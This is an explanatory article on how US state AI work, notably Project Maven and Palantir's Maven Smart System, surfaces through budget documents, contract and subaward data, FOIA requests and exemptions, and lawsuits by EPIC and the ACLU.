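# Public records and procurement disclosures as evidence of state AI development

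## How government AI work enters the public record

Public records of state AI development are publicly available documents that governments produce when they plan, buy, test or audit artificial intelligence. Governments publish some without being asked, such as budget papers, calls for bids, notices of contract awards, audit reports and inventories of agencies' AI systems. They release others only when someone requests them under a freedom-of-information (FOI) law. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups use both kinds as evidence of what a state is building, particularly in defence and intelligence, where officials volunteer little and suppliers have commercial reasons for secrecy.

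In the United States, two long-standing practices generate much of the public record of government AI work. Congress approves money programme by programme, so agencies have to explain in writing what they want it for. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Other countries produce comparable records. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, posts notices of what it wants to buy, and British departments publish records of some of the algorithmic tools they use.

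Most of these records exist to control spending or to give competing suppliers a fair chance, not to describe AI, and their contents reflect that. For example, a contract database has a field for the dollar amount but none for the name of the model.

A record might support three distinct claims, about existence, purchase or capability. The existence claim is the weakest, that an agency is running, or at least planning, a project. The purchase claim is more specific, that a named supplier has agreed to deliver a particular thing for a price. The capability claim concerns what the delivered system can do, how often it fails and under what conditions. A contract for "automated target recognition" is good evidence of a project and a sale, but poor evidence that the software recognises targets. A project may also exist without a record, because secrecy law and bad bookkeeping both leave gaps.

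### From budget line to audit

Lantern is a hypothetical Army project that uses software to scan drone video and flag vehicles for a human analyst. If the Army bought the software under an ordinary contract, the purchase would leave roughly these records.

| Step | Document | Who publishes it | Normally contains | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Budget justification | The Pentagon | Programme title, purpose, sums by year | Supplier, model |
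| Call for bids | Request for proposals | The Army's contracting office | Buyer, requirements, deadline | Winner, final price |
| Award | Award notice and database entry | The Pentagon and the federal procurement database | Buyer, supplier, value, a line on purpose | Model, test results, safeguards |
| Subaward | Subaward report | USAspending.gov, from the main contractor's figures | Subcontractor, amount | Lower tiers of subcontractor |
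| Delivery | Test and acceptance reports | Usually nobody | Performance, faults | (The public seldom sees the document) |
| Audit | Audit report | An inspector general or the GAO | Costs, delays, management failings | Classified detail, independent tests of the model |

Lantern first appears in a budget justification, the document in which an agency explains to the legislature what it plans to spend on each programme. The Pentagon, or Department of Defense (DoD), also named the Department of War since September 2025, posts these documents when the president's budget goes to Congress. A research entry gives a programme number, a short description, the sums for adjacent years and about a paragraph on planned work. A small project may share its budget line with a dozen others, in which case outsiders cannot tell what it costs. At this stage the agency is only requesting the money, and Congress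 may cut it.

A request for proposals (RFP) is the buyer's published description of what it wants suppliers to offer. Federal agencies normally post theirs on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. The RFP is often the most informative free document for an outsider, because the buyer must describe the job before bidders can price it. Lantern's might specify the aircraft, the types of vehicle, a minimum detection rate and a need to run without a network connection. These requirements describe what the Army hoped to get. Sensitive annexes may go only to vetted bidders.

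For years the Pentagon has announced contract awards worth $7.5 million or more in a daily bulletin, and details of smaller awards go into the procurement database. Pentagon contract data appear there after a 90-day lag, according to GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use*, an analysis for contractors. The headline value is often a ceiling, not the amount paid. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) records that Microsoft's agreement to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets had a ceiling of $21.9 billion, which the Army later reduced. The contract itself, with its statement of work and licence terms, does not normally go online, so anyone who wants it has to request it.

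The supplier on the notice may not be the company that built the model. Work that a main contractor passes to another company is a subaward, and the main contractor is supposed to report it for display on USAspending.gov, the official federal spending website, but reporting is patchy. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines subaward reporting in two federal small-business research programmes. GAO estimated that about 70 per cent of their second-phase awards had at least one subcontractor or consultant, yet only 10 per cent of the awards its staff reviewed had any subaward information on the site. Those programmes are not typical of large defence contracts, so the 10 per cent figure should not be applied to Lantern. Reported amounts can also be wrong, and one entry elsewhere in the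 data listed a subaward of $1 quintillion. Procurement rules also exclude supplier agreements that serve many of a contractor's jobs at once, which could easily include a company-wide licence for a language model.

At delivery, the Army finally has evidence of what Lantern can do. Its testers will have run Lantern on sample footage and counted the vehicles it missed, and the supplier will have handed over manuals and perhaps its own evaluation results. No general rule requires the Army to publish any of this. Software also changes after delivery. A supplier may replace the model under the same contract, and the database may record nothing or only a change in the contract amount.

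Auditors can get at such material because they can read internal files and interview officials. An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress, while the GAO is the audit body that works for Congress. Both publish many of their reports, sometimes with a restricted version alongside. Their audits are slow, though. The GAO's 2025 review of Pentagon agreements ran from April 2024 to September 2025 and covered data only through fiscal year 2024. Auditors also depend on what the agency has written down. The GAO found that the Pentagon did not know how many of its prototype projects had led directly to production, because it did not track the standard contracts that followed from them. Nobody had compiled that number, so a records request or lawsuit could not have obtained it either.

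### When the Army uses an "other transaction"

Lantern might well use an other transaction agreement (OTA) instead of an ordinary contract. US agencies make these agreements, often for prototypes, outside the standard procurement rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Officials and the supplier negotiate the terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." This flexibility attracts companies that do not usually sell to the military and dislike its accounting requirements. It also removes some of the oversight that comes with a standard contract, including insight into the supplier's costs.

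The Pentagon can use an OTA for a prototype only if at least one of four conditions is met: a nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part, all significant participants are small or nontraditional firms, government and industry share the cost in a specified way, or a senior procurement official approves an exception. If the agreement was awarded competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may award the production work to the same participants without another competition. For Lantern, this would mean no second call for bids and therefore one fewer public document.

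Pentagon obligations under OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the defence secretary made OTAs the default for projects on the department's software acquisition pathway. An AI project like Lantern is a natural candidate for an OTA.

For most of this period, the duty to publish was weaker for other transaction agreements (OTAs) than for contracts. The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 requires agencies to put information about federal awards on a public website, now USAspending.gov. The Act lists contracts, grants and loans, but does not explicitly include or exclude OTAs. The White House budget office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that agencies should report an OTA according to the type of funding it most resembled, while the Treasury thought agencies should not report OTAs on the site. In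 2023 the GAO found over $40 billion in OTAs missing from the site, and Arkin later put the Pentagon's share alone at $77.5 billion for fiscal years 2021 to 2025.

The Pentagon had reported that money on SAM.gov, where a person who knew to look could find it. But relying on a single specialist source is risky because public access can disappear without notice, as it did in January 2025. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*, found that the Federal Procurement Data System, then the main place to look up OTAs, had stopped showing them to anonymous visitors. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office used these agreements heavily. Readers now had to register with a name and address and accept monitoring to see them. The government restored anonymous access by 28 January and gave Poulson no explanation.

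Even a complete database could obscure who does the work, because the Pentagon places many OTAs through a consortium, a standing group of companies and universities. It often pays a management organisation to run the group. That organisation may issue the request for proposals to members on the government's behalf, and it may then appear in the data as the vendor. Advanced Technology International received more Pentagon OTA money than any other recipient from 2021 to 2024, at $15.5 billion, but passed most of it on to the members doing the work. Consortia accounted for half of all prototype OTA spending in those years. DefenseScoop's *DOD still has work to do on OTA transparency per GAO* (2022) reported that auditors had found the Pentagon's tracking of awards made through third parties inadequate. If Lantern was funded through a consortium, a search for the developer's name could return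 nothing.

Congress has since closed part of the gap. The Stop Secret Spending Act adds OTAs to the awards agencies must report to USAspending.gov. The president signed it on 11 September 2026, according to a local news report, *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026). Under the text the House passed in July, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the Treasury has three years to make the transfer of OTA data automatic. If it has not done so after one year, it must publish a list of the previous year's OTAs with a "detailed description" of each. It must also report every year how much award spending is missing from the site, as a total rather than item by item, and why, for instance because the work is classified or the money went to a lower tier of subcontractor. The act improves the evidence that systems exist and were purchased, but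 it does not require anything to be published about how they perform.

### Asking for the rest

Members of the public can use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request records that the Army does not publish. FOIA covers records held by federal executive agencies, but not those held by Congress or the courts. It also doesn't cover a company's internal files merely because the company sells to the government.

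A request has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them, so a request for "everything about military AI" will fail, while one for "test reports for Lantern from 2025 and 2026" may succeed. The agency has 20 working days, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, to tell the requester whether it will comply, though the documents may follow later. Agencies often miss this deadline. Complex requests to the Pentagon took more than 260 days on average, according to the latest annual figures cited in the Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*.

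Staff then search for the records and read them line by line. They must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so many released pages have black bars with an exemption number beside each. If a page contains commercial information from a supplier, such as Lantern's developer, the agency normally notifies the supplier and lets it object before releasing the page.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency, which again has 20 working days to answer, and can then sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses its first deadline, the requester can sue without appealing. In court, the government must justify what it withholds. It commonly does so with a Vaughn index (named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court case), which describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. The index can itself be useful evidence. An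 entry reading "Lantern test report, 14 pages, March 2026" would establish that somebody had tested the system, even if the agency released none of the report.

Most FOIA disputes are about the contents of known documents, but sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that the requested records exist, on the ground that either answer would itself disclose something exempt. This is called a Glomar response, after a journalist's request for records about the CIA's efforts to suppress the story of the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency used in the 1970s to recover part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

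### The exemptions that matter most for AI

Four of the nine exemptions matter most in AI cases. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. In Lantern's case, it might cover the name of the satellite or aircraft whose pictures the software analyzes, if disclosure would harm national security. Under the executive order on classification, officials may not classify a record to hide a violation of law, an inefficiency or an embarrassment, and classified records are supposed to become public eventually.

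People often confuse controlled unclassified information (CUI) with classified information. The Reporters Committee explains that CUI is not classified, but a statute, rule or government-wide policy requires or permits officials to restrict how they store and share it. The label covers dozens of subjects, from water assessments to data sets with uses in space. A CUI stamp on Lantern's user manual restricts how staff store and share it but does not by itself exempt the manual from FOIA. An official who wants to withhold it has to find an exemption that applies, though the Pentagon has asked Congress for a new one based on the CUI label.

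Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that other statutes protect from disclosure. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) runs to 20 pages, and several entries are directly relevant to AI. One protects intelligence sources and methods, and another protects the functions and organisation of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A third gives similar protection to the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images. If the NSA used a language model to sort intercepts, it could therefore withhold a description of the tool as information about its functions, without showing that the description was classified. Outside intelligence, the list includes certain technical data with military or space applications and certain contractors' proposals, so a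 losing bidder's account of how its model works would usually be withheld.

Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation and legal privilege. If an Army engineer wrote a memo arguing against fielding Lantern because the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, the Army could withhold it as advice given before the decision. The exemption would not cover the final decision or, as a rule, purely factual passages that staff can separate from the advice. Warnings about an AI system tend to take the form of such advice, and the protection for deliberations lasts 25 years.

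Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from outside. It matters more for AI than for most purchases because developers hold so much of the knowledge about their models. For decades the courts read "confidential" narrowly. Under the old test, as Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* describes it, information was confidential only if disclosure was likely either to cause the supplier substantial competitive harm or to impair the government's ability to get such information in the future.

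The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm requirement on 24 June 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in through the federal food-aid programme, and the justices ruled six to three for the retailers. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, the court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the ordinary meaning of "confidential" does not include "substantial competitive harm". The court did not decide whether the assurance is strictly necessary, since the retailers had one.

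Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, agreed that the old test went too far but wanted to keep some requirement of genuine economic harm. Without one, he argued, a tool for examining dealings between government and business would fail "whenever government and business wish it so". Gorsuch answered that Congress had sought a balance, and that businesses need some confidence about what will happen to the sensitive information they hand over.

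Breyer's worry fits AI procurement well. Suppose Lantern's developer gives the Army an evaluation showing that detection rates fall sharply in fog. To withhold it under the old test, the Army would have had to argue that release would seriously help competitors or make suppliers less forthcoming. After *Argus Leader*, it can point out that the company never publishes such results and that the Army promised to keep them private. Congress separately provided in 2016 that an agency should withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, but district courts have disagreed about how much that requires under Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* doesn't protect anything the developer has already made public, such as a score in a published model description.

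## Project Maven in contracts, subcontracts and released files

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone and satellite imagery with AI. It is similar to the hypothetical Lantern, but real and much larger. The Pentagon publicised Maven from the start, so public records did not expose it. The controversy arose from Google's role in building it, which Google employees revealed. Much of what outsiders know about Maven's suppliers comes from federal spending data, which researchers later used to identify more than 30 suppliers besides Google.

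### What the Pentagon published in 2017

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He told a new team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The team would organise the labelling of training data, buy or build software to detect and classify objects, and fit that software into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Breaking Defense (2017), a trade publication, posted the memo online the same month and explained that human analysts could not keep up with the footage.

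The Pentagon soon released more detail itself. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said in a story on the Department of Defense website that the software would first look for 38 classes of object. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan met over 300 people from industry and academia at an event in Maryland in October to discuss Maven's progress and possible partnerships. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the military was already using the technology against Islamic State.

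The public could learn that Project Maven existed, what it was for and who ran it without a records request, but did not know which companies were building the software.

### Google employees disclose the company's role

On 6 March 2018, the technology site Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (2018). Somebody had shared information about the project on an internal Google mailing list the week before, and some of the employees it angered spoke anonymously to the reporters. Google confirmed the work to Vanian (2018) a few hours after the article appeared, in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*. About 4,000 employees later signed a petition against the work, according to Tom's Hardware, and Google let the contract lapse.

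In September 2017 Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, worried in an email to colleagues that a FOIA request would make Google's work on Project Maven public. She proposed a call "to reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar". The email was itself leaked, and The Intercept obtained it and published part of it in 2018 (The Intercept, 2019).

Before employees revealed Google's role in Project Maven, an outsider could have requested the project's contracts in general but would have had no reason to ask about Google. After the disclosure, in about March 2018, The Intercept requested documents on Maven's use of Google technology. In June, Silverman (2018), in *Project Maven Air Force*, requested all written communications with Google about the project.

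### Five thousand pages withheld

The Pentagon told The Intercept that it had found 5,000 pages and would release none of them. It said some contained trade secrets, internal deliberations or personal information. It withheld the whole set under Exemption 3, citing a statute on "critical infrastructure security information". Officials who invoke that statute have to explain why.

Lisa Hershman, the Pentagon's acting chief management officer, signed the explanation in December 2018, nine months after the request. She argued that information about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", would help an adversary identify strengths and weaknesses in how the Pentagon develops and uses AI. The adversary could then disrupt military operations, damage facilities and endanger staff. Hershman accepted that release would have some public value but judged the risk greater.

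The Intercept objected that the statute mostly describes physical hazards such as explosives, chemicals and pipelines, which software development does not resemble. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that all 5,000 pages were too sensitive to release. He called a blanket exemption "the path of least resistance" and thought it tempted agencies because it spared them a detailed review.

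Hershman's argument is much stronger for some documents than for others. A list of conditions in which the software misses vehicles could help an enemy hide them, but it is hard to see how an invoice or a meeting invitation could. FOIA normally requires staff to separate the two kinds. The Intercept wanted to know what the 38 classes of object were and how often the software raised false alarms. The first answer might well have helped an enemy, as might parts of the second, but the refusal covered every page.

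### Looking for Google in the contract data

A search of the spending databases would probably not have revealed Google's role either. The Pentagon confirmed to *The New York Times* in 2018 that Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia technology company. ECS describes itself in its marketing as Maven's prime integrator "since inception". Google would therefore appear in the data only if ECS reported the subaward.

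Jack Poulson, a former Google employee who founded the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, has done the most thorough search of this data. In *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, Poulson (2021) studied three Maven-related ECS contracts, codenamed Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. He could not find Google among the subcontractors on any of them. He suggested that ECS might not have disclosed the subaward, or that Google might have worked under Carahsoft, a reseller of many technology companies' products. Carahsoft does appear in the data, for work that included an object detection algorithm.

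The dates make both explanations uncertain. Kubera, the earliest of the three contracts, began on 28 September 2018, a year after Black's email and more than six months after the Gizmodo story, so Google must have started under some earlier arrangement. The Carahsoft subawards date from 2020 and 2021, long after Google decided to leave, so they are poor evidence about its original work. Google's absence from these contracts does not show that ECS broke the reporting rules in 2017.

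A keyword search would have turned up little from these contracts. One entry for Kubera describes "prototypical state-of-the-art Artificial Intelligence (AI) hardware and software" and mentions neither Maven nor Google. The word "Maven" appears in only two of Kubera's subawards, from October 2019 and March 2021. The contract numbers start with W911QX, as does the number of a later Palantir contract from an Army office at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The project was therefore listed as an Army purchase, although the defence secretary's intelligence staff ran it.

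### What the subaward data did contain

*Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) ranked technology companies by their federal contracts. For the 2021 report, Poulson joined the main contract records from the Federal Procurement Data System to the subaward records on USAspending.gov. He also linked subsidiaries and alternative spellings to their parent companies, because official data often lists these as unrelated firms.

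Poulson then looked for any subaward that mentioned Maven, traced it to its main contract and read the descriptions of all the other subawards on that contract. Many were full of abbreviations, which he decoded by searching for them elsewhere in the data. One company, for example, was paid to put "Maven appliances" into SC2S. An unrelated subaward for the F-22 fighter spelled out the term as Amazon's Secret Cloud Compute Service, so he inferred that the military was moving Maven software into Amazon's classified cloud.

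He identified 33 AI and analytics suppliers this way, with subawards totaling about $198 million. The table lists six of the suppliers.

| Supplier | Subawards | Dates | Work described in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | 2019–2020 | Analysis of drone video, including wide-area surveillance |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | 2019–2021 | Drone video, satellite images, facial recognition |
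| Palantir | $24.2 million | 2018 | "Software licenses" |
| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | 2020 | Object detection in drone video, forecasting for Covid-19 relief |
| Scale AI | $5.6 million | 2020 | Tools for labelling video |
| Zignal Labs | $1.9 million | 2020 | Collection of publicly available information |

The data added a good deal to what employees had revealed in 2018. Maven had continued after Google left, and two of Google's main competitors were among the largest subcontractors. The project had also expanded well beyond drone video. The startup Clarifai was working on facial recognition, and other companies were analysing captured documents and social media. Press coverage followed, including Tech Brew's *New report reveals details on controversial Pentagon surveillance project, and more* (2021).

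The method has weaknesses. Poulson linked Avalanche to Maven through a single subaward, which funded an attempt to connect Maven with software on a Coast Guard aircraft. Some of the money on that contract may have had nothing to do with Maven. Five suppliers had only the description "examine data and develop algorithms", which could describe many kinds of work. ECS, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir did not answer Poulson's questions, so he had to infer the details from descriptions and product lines. The data also contains no test results.

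In March 2022 slides titled *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven*, Poulson (2022) compared his findings with the contracts that the Pentagon's inspector general had named in an evaluation of Maven that January. For September 2018 to February 2020, the inspector general listed three ECS contracts, Pavement, Kubera and Bronze. Poulson had described the first two four months earlier but had not found Bronze. Finding two of the three from public data alone is impressive, but a careful search could still miss an entire contract.

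Poulson's FOIA requests were more useful at another agency than on Maven. Customs and Border Protection answered one by releasing a statement of work for a purchase through a reseller, Thundercat Technology. It committed the parties to using Google's cloud AI on thermal images from border surveillance towers. The contract record alone would have shown a sale by Thundercat. A statement of work can therefore identify the developer whose technology a reseller is selling, if the agency releases it.

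### The Pentagon removes a contract

In 2024 the Pavement contract disappeared from both official spending sites. Poulson (2024), in *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased*, reported that the government had paid out $142.4 million under it. A related $52.3 million contract, for collecting publicly available and commercial data on an Army network, had also disappeared. Poulson found no trace of Pavement's removal in the procurement system's published feed of deleted contracts. Kubera and Avalanche, with payouts of $189.9 million and $117.1 million, were still online.

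Ten days after Poulson asked about the deletions, a Pentagon spokesperson cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* explains both. The first lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies may keep out of the database, including those that would compromise national security or reveal classified information. The second covers agencies outside the regulation, such as the CIA. The spokesperson would not say which agency was involved or whether national security was the reason.

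Poulson's work partly supports Hershman's worry about information "in the aggregate". Individual subaward descriptions disclosed little, but a reader who combined them could see which sensors Maven used, which companies built the models and which classified cloud hosted the software. It is less clear what the Pentagon gained by deleting one contract out of three after the details had been public for three years. Tech Inquiry kept copies of both deleted records, which anyone can still search. Without those copies, an outsider who began work at the end of 2024 would have found no official entry for Pavement and no notice that one had existed.

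### Palantir's Maven Smart System

Palantir, a data analytics company, appears in the subaward data for December 2018 and is now Maven's best-known supplier. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map, and AI models mark possible targets. Users can compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike and order the strike from the same screen. Palantir sells the system to the Pentagon as a main contractor, so its awards are much easier to find than Google's work was.

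| Date | Award or decision | Published value | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract for the system's "prototype" | Up to $480 million | Pentagon contract notice |
| September 2024 | Contract to extend access to the military services | About $100 million | Company statement and trade press |
| May 2025 | Increase in the 2024 contract's ceiling | $795 million more, for a total of $1.275 billion | Pentagon contract notice |
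| January 2026 | One-year order by Army Sustainment Command | Up to $3.2 million | Contract database |
| March 2026 | Decision to make the system a programme of record | None | Memo seen by Bloomberg |
| 2026 | Budget request for fiscal year 2027 | $2.3 billion, shared with another system | Budget documents |

The Army disclosed in its short first notice that it had solicited one bid and received one. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, reproduces the text. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the deal would bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as transport. Palantir executives named the five commands to reporters. In September GovCon Wire covered the separate contract for the military services.

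The Pentagon announced the 2025 increase in a single paragraph. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked who would receive the extra licences, referred the questions to the Army, and that an Army official referred those about operational use back to the Pentagon. The Army official said that the ceiling had been raised to allow for future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made". By mid-2026 the government had committed only $328.9 million under the contract, according to HigherGov, or about a quarter of the ceiling.

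That sum does not cover everything the military spends on the system. The U.S. Marine Corps announced a licence for the entire service in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025). The January 2026 order, which HigherGov lists as a non-competitive purchase, has a different parent contract. Palantir also has an Army-wide agreement for data and software worth up to $10 billion over a decade, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026), but that figure covers far more than Maven. Tom's Hardware has called Maven a $13 billion programme, about ten times the published ceiling of Palantir's main contract for the system.

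In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, with a formal place in the Pentagon's budget and acquisition system. Bloomberg Government, whose reporters had seen the memo, revealed the order in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Feinberg also moved oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The $2.3 billion request that followed covers both the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, another system for managing battles, so outsiders cannot work out Maven's share from the total.

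The Palantir contracts do not cover the whole of Maven either. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has been producing Maven's computer-vision models, and ECS (2026) was still advertising its part in that agency's programme. In May 2025 the agency's director said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. CSIS has since suggested about 80,000 for Palantir's system, but it extrapolated that figure from the company's claim that its user base doubles every six months.

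The two Pentagon notices also omit the name of the language model inside the system. CSIS identifies it as Anthropic's Claude. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks, before the Pentagon made its own agreement with Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic was working under a main contractor, as Google had under ECS, but this time the companies publicised the arrangement themselves.

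Evidence about the system's performance has come mostly from officials, Palantir and researchers with access to them. CSIS reports that the system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. It also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting team of about 20 people matched the output of an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. Neither figure measures how often Maven's models mistake something harmless for a target, which The Intercept had tried to find out in 2018.

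## Lawsuits for AI records of US intelligence bodies

When The Intercept requested files on Maven, the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages. Requesters can sue after such a refusal, and two civil-liberties groups have sued for AI records from other national security bodies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research centre, sued a government commission on AI in 2019 and received its first records four months later. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2024. More than a year later, the parties were still negotiating or processing records.

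### Was the AI commission an "agency"?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, was vice chair. The other members included the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. Microsoft and Amazon were Maven subcontractors at about the same time, so outsiders had good reason to want to know what the commission was discussing.

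By September 2019 the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private. EPIC had asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February. It asked the commission in September and sued 16 days later. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate processing because EPIC had not shown irreparable harm. He then considered whether FOIA applied to the commission.

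In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the wording of the commission's statute made it subject to FOIA. FOIA covers only an "agency", a term that includes any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had placed the commission in the executive branch and called it an "independent establishment". EPIC had pointed to ten other bodies that Congress had described in similar terms, among them the Postal Service and the National Archives, and all ten had websites for FOIA requests. The same statute also created a second temporary body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and expressly exempted it from FOIA, but gave the AI commission no such exemption.

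The government preferred a test from *Soucie v. David*, a 1971 appeals court case, under which FOIA covers a body only if it has substantial authority independent of the president. The AI commission could only review and recommend, so the government argued that it failed this test. It also argued that applying FOIA to the commission would raise constitutional concerns about the separation of powers. McFadden replied that courts use the *Soucie* test for units inside the White House, and the commission was not one. Constitutional concerns can help a judge choose between two readings of an ambiguous statute, but McFadden found the statute unambiguous.

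Whether a body sits in the White House or elsewhere in the executive branch still matters under FOIA. The Trump administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency inside the Executive Office of the President, but in March 2025 a judge made a preliminary ruling that it was probably an agency subject to FOIA anyway, according to *FOIA Court Case Update Presentation Materials* (Huff and Heise, 2026). Congress could exempt a future AI commission from FOIA with a single sentence, and a president who placed one in the White House would give the government a much better argument against disclosure than it had against EPIC.

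### Open meetings

EPIC also relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without waiting for a request.

After failing to show that the commission was not an agency, the government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). FOIA defines "agency" more broadly than the older definition that the advisory committee law relies on. The commission met FOIA's definition because it was an establishment in the executive branch, but it did not meet the older one because it could neither make binding decisions nor compel testimony. It could therefore be an advisory committee as well.

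The government argued in the alternative that the commission fell under an exclusion for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden found that the commissioners were neither permanent nor part-time in the legal sense. They had day jobs, met irregularly and would lose their posts when the commission expired.

The two laws treat internal discussion differently. FOIA's Exemption 5 lets an agency keep its deliberations private, while an advisory committee is supposed to deliberate in public. McFadden answered that the advisory committee law incorporates the FOIA exemptions, and that a court could resolve any conflict when the commission tried to withhold a particular record. On 1 June 2020 he ruled that the commission had to open its meetings and records.

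### What the commission's files contained

The commission released 105 pages in January 2020 and sent 13 more batches by the end of February 2021. The Pentagon and three other government bodies also released records. EPIC has published the files with a summary of each batch.

The April and May 2020 releases gave outsiders their first view of the commission's closed working groups. An internal report on China described the "draconian" consequences of AI surveillance there, but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. An outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and discussed "sociometers", wearable devices that record how much employees talk and move. Later batches contained emails from Schmidt and the members who worked at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form.

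EPIC campaigns against many of these uses of AI, so it picks out passages that worry it in its summaries. The files are better evidence of what the commission read and who took part than of what the commissioners believed, since a striking phrase in a staff report may not reflect their views. As EPIC describes them, the files contain little about any AI system that an agency had built or bought.

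The order to open meetings may have mattered more, because it took effect while the commission was still deliberating. The commissioners approved their final report on 1 March 2021 after a series of public meetings. The first of Schmidt's emails were not released until 31 December 2020, and the last batch from the commission arrived three days before the vote. The parties settled that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), and the commission closed in October.

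### The ACLU asks about the NSA

In its final report, the commission called for "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle" by 2025. Within the month, the ACLU (2021) quoted that goal in a FOIA request for national security agencies' AI records. Three years later, it made a narrower request about the NSA. Spending records are little help with the NSA because the government publishes the total intelligence budget but not each agency's share.

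On 7 March 2024, the ACLU sent the same request to the NSA, the Pentagon's inspector general and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) lists the records requested.

| Record | How the ACLU knew about it |
|---|---|
| Joint inspector-general evaluation of the NSA's use of AI, and responses to it | The inspectors general had announced it |
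| Roadmap for adopting AI in cyber operations | Congress had required it by law |
| NSA roadmap and strategic study on AI | The NSA's director and deputy director had mentioned them |
| Five-year plan | The director had mentioned it |
| 60-day study of generative AI | The director had mentioned it |
| Assessments of risks to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights since 2022 | General request, with no title given |

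The list is so specific because NSA officials had discussed their plans in public. General Paul Nakasone, then the director, spoke about the strategic study in September 2023 (Defense One, *NSA 'recently completed' AI strategic study, director says*, 2023). The cyber roadmap could be the most informative item for outsiders, because Congress had told its writers to identify AI systems already in use, systems acquired and any prototypes under way.

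The NSA and ODNI refused to speed up the request. The Pentagon's inspector general agreed, but warned it might still miss the deadline. None of them had released a page by 25 April, when the ACLU sued in federal court in New York.

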